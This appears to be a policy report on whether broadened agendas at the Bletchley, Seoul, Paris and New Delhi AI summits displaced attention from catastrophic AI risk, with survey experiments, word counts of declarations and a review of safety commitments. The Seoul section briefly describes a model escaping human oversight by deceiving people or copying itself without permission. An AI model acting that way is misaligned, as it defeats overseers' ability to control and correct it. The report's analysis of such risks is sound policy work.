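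Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be.

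The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading none. Results marked "clear" remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (clear) | — | +0.25 (clear) |
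| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (clear) | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause it. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment it made them slightly more concerned. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and was partly a replication.

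In all groups of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Changing that order would probably take more than five headlines, and the experiments did not measure the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister with one free hour has to choose which to work on.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists had already proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Some studies of the 2008 recession supported it, finding that economic trouble had reduced concern about climate change. The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test the hypothesis on a much larger shock.

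Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, on the effect on respondents and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During the first lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid-19.

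In a collection of about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following six months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. It concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, with little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

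*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence on finite worry mixed and cites work in which armed conflict reduced worry about the climate. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that school strikes, wildfires and new climate laws in 2019 may have offset some of the pandemic's effect, or that climate change had by then become a permanent worry for many people. Catastrophic AI risk is much newer to most people, so concern about it may be easier to displace.

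### Why diplomats may be different

The displacement argument is about the hours officials spend on a subject, so the findings on attention are more relevant to it than the findings on worry. A minister can remain just as worried about loss of control and still spend the whole summit on investment. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are therefore weaker evidence against the argument than they may seem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

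The tweets do not prove that one issue displaces another among diplomats either. Covid-19 was a far larger shock than a working group on AI skills. People also choose what to tweet about, while officials usually have assigned subjects and instructions from their capitals. Governments can also hire more officials, and growing interest in AI may lead them to, whereas the public can hardly expand its attention in the same way.

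On the other hand, some features of diplomacy make competition for attention fiercer than it is among the public. A leader has only a few hours at a summit and needs something to announce at the end. When a text requires consensus, one disputed paragraph can take up the time set aside for several others. Officials also follow their leaders' priorities, so a change in those priorities can move specialists off work they would otherwise have continued.

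### The reverse complaint

Critics were saying that catastrophic risk drew attention away from other AI issues well before anyone blamed broad agendas for crowding it out. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The paper also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who said that those worried about existential risk were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe at the expense of many others. Trade unions made a similar complaint about the Bletchley summit, where they wanted more time for the effects of AI on workers.

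Some of these critics object to who decides what counts as urgent. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups in the global North have defined the main danger in a way that overlooks people already suffering harm, and points to misinformation in Kenya. The paper questions whether existential risk should come first, though it does not propose ignoring it altogether. It also says that the usual debate about immediate harms describes the problems of the global South poorly.

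In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) called existential risks a distraction and welcomed their near-disappearance from the Paris summit. Yet his list of real and urgent risks includes new kinds of cyberattack and AI that helps amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, which are catastrophic risks on most definitions. He wanted governments to keep testing for misuse and to stop worrying about loss of control, so he was partly defending frontier security. He also claimed that the Seoul summit had dealt with almost nothing but safety, which is an exaggeration, since innovation and inclusion were official themes there.

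Both complaints assume that the competing subjects draw on the same supply of attention. If leaders' time is fixed, each could be right about a different summit. Both are weaker if governments responded to new subjects by adding meetings and staff.

People on each side tend to treat attention as scarce only when it suits their argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and concludes that the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms "simply is not true". Anyone who accepts that reasoning should be equally doubtful that talk of crop yields distracts from catastrophe. They could reasonably reply that ministers' time is limited in a way that public concern is not, but that would also support the complaint that Bletchley left too little time for labour and rights.

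The later summits offer a rough test of whether catastrophic risk was competing for attention with rights, labour and corporate power. If it was, its decline after Seoul should have left more room for them. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, saw no such gain. They wrote that solidarity and societal impact had never been central to the summits and now seemed to have been sidelined completely. They reported that civil society groups in New Delhi had no part in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. They described the summits since Paris as moving away from both governance and safety, and towards innovation and national AI champions.

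Alanoca and Okolo were criticising the summits and did not count the hours or speakers given to each topic, so their account is only suggestive. If it is right, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about workers' rights have been blaming each other for losing summit time that went to investment and industry.

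## What did the four summit declarations say about catastrophic risk?

The four summits produced five declarations and statements, because leaders and ministers adopted separate texts in Seoul. Counting the words about catastrophic risk in each text gives a firmer comparison than impressions of the events. Governments wrote far less about catastrophic risk in Paris and New Delhi than they had at Bletchley. But the longest treatment of the subject is in the Seoul ministers' statement, which also covers innovation and inclusion at length.

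### Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with the benefits of AI, covering public services, food security, clean energy and the UN's sustainable development goals. It then lists concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, and calls all of them "critically important". It first discusses frontier AI in the fourth paragraph.

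The Bletchley Declaration covers both main routes to catastrophe. The governments that signed it wrote that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse, or from problems of control when a system does not do what people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They added that the danger was hard to judge because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

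Officials negotiated this wording before the summit and aimed to settle the text by 25 October, a week before the opening. Fortune (2023) quoted a draft of 16 October in which the harm came from the models' "most dangerous capabilities". The final text replaced "dangerous" with "significant", which made the models sound less threatening, but kept the word "catastrophic".

The governments gave developers of frontier models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and mentioned testing and evaluation as ways to meet it. They also encouraged these developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) approved of the phrase about responsibility and pointed out that most of these developers are well-resourced technology companies.

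The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies to deal with them, including tools for safety testing. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. None of them accepted a deadline for regulation or a duty to test any particular model.

The same declaration contains much of what people associate with the later summits, and more than half of its text is about subjects other than frontier risk. Governments favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and saw a use for common principles and codes of conduct. They welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap.

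### Seoul

The leaders who met in Seoul six months later wrote very little about frontier risk. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) added innovation and inclusivity to safety in its title, and the leaders described all three as related goals. In their one sentence on frontier AI, they recognised the particular responsibility of the organisations that develop and deploy it, and noted companies' safety commitments.

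The Seoul Declaration supported the creation of AI safety institutes and included an annex on the science of AI safety. The annex proposed that countries share information about models, monitor safety incidents and design tests together. Such work could help prevent a catastrophe, but the annex doesn't mention catastrophe or frontier AI.

The leaders' meeting also had a broad purpose. Its title included the words "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The organisers planned to ask a few participants how they were carrying out their Bletchley commitments, including those on model safety, and how they were supporting innovation and inclusivity.

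The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries issued a much more detailed statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it along with all the other Seoul texts. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to a non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had described both risks in much vaguer terms.

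The ministers also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models that were developed in their countries and could pose severe risks. They planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would become severe unless someone reduced it. One might be the point at which a model helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The ministers wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

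The governments worded the plan cautiously, "with the ambition of" developing proposals, but nothing else in the five texts comes as close to a deadline for limiting catastrophic risk. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, led with the thresholds and added that countries had stressed innovation and inclusivity.

Most of the ministers' statement is about other subjects, including copyright, digital public services, support for start-ups, retraining workers and low-power chips. The ministers also promised to promote AI education and wanted developing countries to take part in joint research. Negotiators could evidently agree on a detailed passage about severe risks while working on many other topics.

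Of the four summits' declarations, only the Seoul texts use the word "interoperability", so it can hardly have taken space from catastrophic risk in the Paris and New Delhi declarations. In Seoul, it was often a way of working together on safety. The leaders wanted interoperability between countries' frameworks for governing AI, and in their annex they applied it to technical methods in safety research. The ministers applied it to the work of the safety institutes.

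### Paris

In Paris, governments set out six priorities, including reducing digital divides and making AI sustainable, but none was about frontier AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). One priority was to make AI "safe", but this was one of seven adjectives in a list that included "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

The governments returned to safety near the end, in a paragraph of three sentences. They wrote that the benefits of AI depend on advancing trust and safety. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also pledged to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Information integrity means the reliability of the information people receive, which can be damaged by fake videos, for example.

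The Paris Statement uses the word "risk" in only one place. The governments credited earlier work on frontier AI but did not set out the next step. The statement omits both the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready for this summit and the international safety report.

On other subjects, the Paris text is more concrete than the Bletchley one. Its signatories announced a platform to support public-interest AI projects, including help with data, computing power and training. They backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on its energy use. They also repeated their commitment to set up the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel. The problems they wanted to address included inequality between countries and market concentration.

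They described their discussion of energy as the first at a summit to be open to companies and civil society as well as governments. The ministers in Seoul had already raised the subject by encouraging greener data centres.

The copy of the statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes a note that the statement covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The declarations are therefore weak evidence of what governments thought about military AI, which might also cause a catastrophe.

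### New Delhi

The final New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section on each of the summit's seven themes. The "Secure and Trusted AI" section comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. In it, governments wrote that a deeper understanding of the "potential security aspects" of AI remained important. They also recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

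This passage resembles one from Bletchley, where governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "potential risks" and the actions needed to address them. In New Delhi, they wrote "security aspects" instead of "risks" and "important" instead of "especially urgent", and did not mention actions.

"Security aspects" could cover anything from the theft of customer data to an attack with an engineered virus. A news agency report in the Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), described the declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation to devastating new pathogens. The journalists supplied those examples, as the governments had not named any particular danger in the section. The problem that the declaration describes most clearly is AI's growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

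The declaration contains few demands. Its main security initiative is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries can adapt. Other sections cover a charter on access to AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI, and a network of scientific institutions. Governments wrote six times that they "take note" of such initiatives, which in diplomacy means acknowledging them without necessarily endorsing them.

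Lack of space does not explain why catastrophic risk is missing. At 102 words, "Secure and Trusted AI" is the second-longest of the seven thematic sections, three words shorter than the one on access to AI resources. The Bletchley sentence about catastrophic harm would have added only 22 words. Negotiators might still have lacked the time to agree on such a sentence, or some governments might have refused to accept it.

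The section's title changed before the summit. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, had called two of the planned themes "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". An official statement of 8 February, reported in Free Press Journal's *‘India AI Impact Summit 2026’ To Focus On 7 Chakras* (2026), still used those names. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), sent to delegations two days later, contained a revised draft that replaced "Safe" with "Secure" and "Inclusion" with "Access". The final declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "inclusive".

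The final text differs from that draft only in small corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation. Negotiators had therefore settled the wording on security at least six days before the summit began. The draft already left out catastrophic risk, so competing demands on the attention of leaders and ministers during the summit week did not cause the omission.

The words "inclusion" and "safety" disappeared from the titles together, so it is also hard to argue that inclusion pushed safety out of the text. One or more governments may have objected to these words, but the draft does not record who asked for the changes. The titles in public announcements may also have been out of date by then.

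An earlier ministerial meeting in the same city had a different result. In July 2024, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, adopted a declaration in New Delhi that acknowledged emerging risks from advanced AI systems, including risks to safety and security and possible malicious use (GPAI, 2024). Ministers meeting in India were evidently able to write about such risks, although this was a different group and they met nineteen months earlier.

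### Counting the words

The table covers the main body of each final text. It leaves out titles, section headings, paragraph numbers, lists of signatories and the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration. A hyphenated word counts as one word. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", but "safety" does not include "safe".

The last column gives the share of words in passages mainly about the dangers of frontier AI or how to address them. If a whole paragraph is about this subject, all of it counts; otherwise, only the relevant sentences count.

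| Text | Words (approx.) | "Risk" | "Catastrophic" | "Frontier" | "Safety" | "Voluntary" | Share on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1,135 | 18 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 45% |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 680 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3% |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 1,770 | 22 | 0 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 36% |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 795 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0% |
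| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Because the texts differ in length, word rates are a fairer measure than totals. Per thousand words, "risk" appears about 16 times in the Bletchley declaration, 12 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, 6 times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. For all five words, the results are the same in the 10 February draft as in the final New Delhi text.

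The last column depends on judgement about what to count. Counting the whole safety section of the Seoul ministers' statement would raise its share from 36% to about 50%, and counting the Seoul leaders' paragraph on safety institutes would raise theirs from 3% to about 14%. A broader count could also include the Paris sentence praising the earlier summits, which is about 4% of that text, and New Delhi's whole section on security, which is about 11%. Even on this broader count, frontier risk takes up a large part of only the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

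When the decline appears to have happened depends on which Seoul text is compared with Bletchley. The leaders' declaration suggests that governments had nearly stopped writing about frontier risk within six months, while the ministers' statement suggests that the decline came later, between May 2024 and February 2025. Governments were clearly still willing to write about the subject in Seoul, but the leaders adopted the text that said less about it. This is consistent with the idea that leaders' attention is especially scarce, but leaders also commonly leave the details to their ministers.

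Seoul also shows that a falling share of the text need not mean less work on frontier risk. The topic's share fell from 45% of the Bletchley text to 36% of the ministers' statement, but the ministers' statement was much longer, and the number of words on frontier risk rose from about 515 to about 640. The same difficulty in interpreting shares arises in research on the European Council's conclusions.

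### What the counts can show

Searching for single words can mislead. "Catastrophic" does not appear in the declarations after Bletchley, but the ministers in Seoul gave a fuller account of catastrophic risk than the governments at Bletchley had. They used "severe" eight times, including in their paragraphs on weapons and on the loss of human oversight. One of their 20 uses of "safety" is in the phrase "social safety nets", and one of the four uses in the Paris declaration is in the official name of the Bletchley summit.

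The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration and not at all in the Bletchley declaration, although neither is binding. The repetition suggests that the New Delhi negotiators wanted to make clear that their initiatives were not obligations.

A declaration can also cover a subject without using a particular word for it. "Inclusive" appears six times in the Bletchley Declaration, which also mentions "capacity building", but New Delhi's declaration uses neither term. The New Delhi text still discusses inclusion and development throughout, in passages about affordable access, skills and scientific infrastructure. Counting only these terms would make India's summit seem less concerned with those subjects than Britain's.

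Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text discusses catastrophic risk under other names. Neither has a passage about weapons, misuse, loss of control or serious harm from advanced models. The word count is therefore a fair guide to these two texts, which dropped the subject as well as the terms for it.

The counts are much weaker evidence of how much attention negotiators gave a topic. Negotiators can work all night on a sentence and then delete it, or copy a paragraph from an earlier declaration in minutes. The final text does not show how many people worked on a passage, how senior they were or what else they had to do. Successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change would be better evidence.

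Governments can discuss a subject and leave it out of their declaration, or put their conclusions in other documents. Brookings described the New Delhi event as more of a trade show than a policy conference, but found that safety still played a part in the discussions. At Bletchley, the UK government, as host, issued a separate account of the discussions, the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

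The wording of a declaration still matters to officials who need a mandate for further work. A civil servant who wants money to test frontier models can cite what governments resolved at Bletchley or the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. The Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration would be less useful for this purpose, because the first offers only a sentence praising earlier summits and the second only a general interest in security.

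## What became of the safety commitments, and was the broader agenda to blame?

Governments and companies made four main commitments on frontier AI security at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Two of these, the scientific report and the network of AI safety institutes, are still producing work in 2026. Companies have carried out only part of what they promised, and the later declarations omitted the ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds. If a crowded agenda was to blame, the commitments that needed ministers' time should have suffered most and those with their own staff least.

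In the table, "kept" means the promised work continues, and "weakened" means people did less than they promised or later withdrew part of the promise. "Dropped" means the work no longer appears in the summit declarations, and "moved" means others took it up elsewhere. The last row covers the promises companies made in New Delhi.

| Undertaking | Who made it | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
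| International AI Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Kept |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies in Seoul, later 20 | 12 had published safety frameworks by December 2025; Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in February 2026 | Weakened, partly moved into law |
| Shared thresholds for severe risks | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU in Seoul | Absent from the Paris and New Delhi declarations; some laws and codes ask companies to set their own thresholds | Dropped from the declarations, partly moved |
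| Network of AI safety institutes | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU in Seoul | Launched in 2024, renamed in 2025, first joint guidance in 2026 | Kept, with a narrower stated purpose |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Companies in New Delhi | Promises on usage data and on testing in more languages | New, and not about catastrophic risk |

### The report and the network

The safety report has continued through two changes of summit host. Its first edition came out a week before the Paris summit and had more than a hundred contributors, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The organisers gave the report little space at the summit, so Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads it, discussed the risks at side events. He and his colleagues published the second edition a year later. Some leaders had stopped paying attention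 to the report by then, but its mandate and writers were still in place.

In Seoul, leaders agreed to launch the network of institutes, whose tasks were to include monitoring safety incidents, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In their mission statement, which the Government of Canada reproduces in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they referred to "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

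A year later, the members took "safety" out of the group's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, as the UK government announced in December 2025 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, days after the Paris summit.

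The network kept working under its new name. In 2026, its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice for outside organisations that test AI models. The British institute, AISI, describes it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, keep records, and draw out a model's full ability, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The members plan to work next on testing AI agents.

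These methods are useful for frontier security, but equally useful to a business choosing a chatbot. The network's recent announcements are mostly about trust and adoption and do not mention monitoring safety incidents. Members still address dangerous capabilities, though. The Canadian institute, for example, published advice on which details evaluators should keep secret, such as test data about chemical and biological weapons.

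The same ten members, including the United States, belonged to the network in 2024 and 2026. Their cooperation continued through a change of American administration and two summits with broad agendas. The institutes have their own staff and budgets and can meet alongside scientific conferences, so they do not depend on a summit's host country for time on the agenda.

### What the companies did

In Seoul, companies promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. More organisations joined later, and officials updated the list on 7 February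 2025, three days before the summit opened (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI from China; Inflection AI from the United States; Mistral AI from France, which hosted the Paris summit; and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

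Companies also made different commitments in their published frameworks. METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of the frameworks and conditions for stopping development in eight. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) included both. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down both parts of their promise not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not control.

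Some companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, starting with Anthropic in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. But most of the twelve companies with frameworks published theirs after Seoul, so the promise made there and its deadline may have had some effect.

Anthropic then weakened its own policy. On 24 February 2026, it removed its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company also turned its commitment to protect model weights from theft by foreign states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

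Anthropic said it made the change because, if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A footnote in the old pledge had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer an honest statement of the limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

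Nothing in Anthropic's explanation of its new policy concerns the agenda of the New Delhi summit, although the timing could suggest a link, because the company published the policy four days after the summit's scheduled end. Someone who believes the broader agenda displaced safety work could still argue for an indirect link. Companies find it hard to stop alone, so governments were supposed to agree on thresholds that would apply to all of them, and Anthropic might have kept its pledge if ministers had finished that work. This is possible, but the ministers' thresholds would also have been voluntary, and a competitor could have ignored them.

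Legislators in California, New York and Brussels have taken some of the companies' Seoul promises further than any later summit did, by making them law. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so changing its voluntary policy does not release it from them.

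### What happened to the ministers' thresholds

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said of the ministers' plan in Seoul that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on the level at which risks become severe. The companies could not do the countries' part for themselves. Computer Weekly also quoted Beth Barnes, the head of METR, who called international agreement on such red lines "vital".

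The difference between company thresholds and shared ones matters because companies set theirs differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "high" threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. If attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model, Meta could conclude that its own model had not crossed the threshold, while OpenAI, using its 2021 baseline, would not consider the competitor's model.

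Officials may have kept discussing the plan in private or in other forums after it disappeared from the declarations. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. SB 53 also covers thresholds. Both let developers set the thresholds themselves, so they turn the companies' part of the Seoul plan into rules without carrying out the governments' part.

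Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, had expected the summits to coordinate this work. His September 2024 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), described a system in which government institutes would test the leading models, the scientific report would inform them, and summits would take place every six to twelve months. The institutes and the report still exist, but the summits no longer coordinate the work, and sixteen months will pass between those in New Delhi and Geneva.

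### What companies promised in New Delhi

The Indian government did obtain new promises from companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reported. All five American companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

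One promise is to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that policymakers can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The other is to test models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune report, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Global Government Forum reported the Indian technology ministry as saying that governments and organisations would develop data, benchmarks and expertise for this testing, and that participants could choose their own methods.

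In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language commitment the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy. The commitment could help with frontier security if companies also checked whether their safeguards against dangerous requests work in those languages. But the aim is for models to work well for more people, and neither commitment mentions weapons, loss of control or a condition for stopping.

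Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of this reached the official outcome. The organisers had the right companies in the room but asked them for something other than commitments on these risks.

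### Was there too little time?

New Delhi had seven working groups, and Paris had five workstreams and no session on the Seoul promises. A lack of time would easily explain both facts. Some European officials were tired of attending so many meetings. After Paris, they told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more AI summits and would rather concentrate on work already under way at the UN and in the Global Partnership on AI.

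But around a hundred side events took place over about ten days, and an hour would have been enough to ask each company whether it had published the framework it promised and, if not, why. CSIS found that many of the companies had met the deadline and had a framework ready. None of them presented it at the event, and they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. The organisers and companies evidently preferred to spend the time on other things.

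In New Delhi, the group on safe and trusted AI met separately. Transformer reported before the summit that the group planned two outputs, the Trusted AI Commons and a global governance framework with few available details. The group could have asked companies for progress reports on their Seoul frameworks or returned to the ministers' thresholds. Its members may have had too few staff for this, but it is at least as likely that they had other priorities.

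Displacement by the broader agenda is a better explanation for what happened to the thresholds. Agreeing where a risk becomes severe requires technical work, negotiation between governments and ministers' approval. Governments had less than nine months to do all this before the Paris summit, which was much larger and had five workstreams to prepare. If the same officials had to do both, the broader agenda probably displaced work on the thresholds.

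### What the hosts wanted

The French and Indian governments had their own reasons to hold a different kind of summit. President Macron wanted to attract investment to the French AI industry, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. In his speech, he pointed to France's nuclear power stations as an advantage for AI companies that need electricity. He described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, but CSIS noted that he left out safety and fundamental rights, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

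India's totals were larger still. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said the country could expect over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Nolan thinks Indian conglomerates account for much of it. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. Together they exceed the minister's total, but most of the money would arrive after his two-year period. Governments at such events have a strong incentive to announce the largest figure they can, so the totals are better evidence of what the hosts wanted to achieve than of what companies will spend.

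Abhishek Singh told Transformer that one of India's three main goals was to present the country as the provider of AI services "for the whole world". In December 2025, a junior minister had said that the summit should be judged by the lives it improved, not the number of declarations it produced, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2025). A host with these aims would have little reason to use its influence to negotiate thresholds, even with a short agenda.

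Britain's motives were fairly similar. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a government that wanted economic benefits from AI and had chosen a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Britain lacked the American government's influence over the industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight, but it could bring governments together to discuss safety. Sunak's choice of subject gave Britain a leading role, just as investment and development gave leading roles to France and India.

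Organisers' opinions of the risks also influenced how they used the time, since organisers who believe the danger is remote will put it aside even when they have time for it. RUSI noted that banners in the main hall in Paris promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", so Anne Bouverot was in line with the official message when she called existential risk "science fiction". Singh's view was milder. He thought the worst had not happened, but he accepted that there were risks and gave the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

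### Did Washington change the agenda?

The French change of direction began before Donald Trump's election on 5 November 2024, which brought in an administration much less interested in AI safety. When the Seoul summit ended in May 2024, while Joe Biden was still a candidate, the UK government was already calling the next summit the "AI Action Summit". CSIS regards the change of name from "safety" to "action" as the clearest early sign that France wanted to concentrate on adopting AI.

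The summit had moved away from a name about safety while Biden was still in office, but we can't tell from the name when France fixed its five workstreams. If it did so before the election, the new administration had no part in the choice. French officials may have chosen some of them with Trump in mind if they decided afterwards, although the workstream on the public interest was probably not meant to please him.

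Vice-President JD Vance set out the new administration's views to leaders in Paris in his first speech abroad. He said the United States meant to keep its lead in AI, warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology, and urged Europeans to be optimistic. He criticised the EU's laws on online content and data protection for burdening American companies, and ruled out working with authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance. CSIS found that he and Macron largely agreed on stressing opportunity and investment over risk. France had already pushed safety off the agenda, so Vance had little need to do so.

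The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris Statement for almost opposite reasons. Britain complained that the statement dealt weakly with global governance and national security, which supports critics who thought the text too thin on security. CSIS reports that the American objections included the references to inclusivity and diversity. A broad agenda may therefore have lost France an important signature over subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk.

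That problem is separate from displacement, because a subject can make a text unacceptable to a government without taking time from other subjects. It is also unclear whether a shorter text would have satisfied the Americans, since they reportedly wanted existential risk left out as well.

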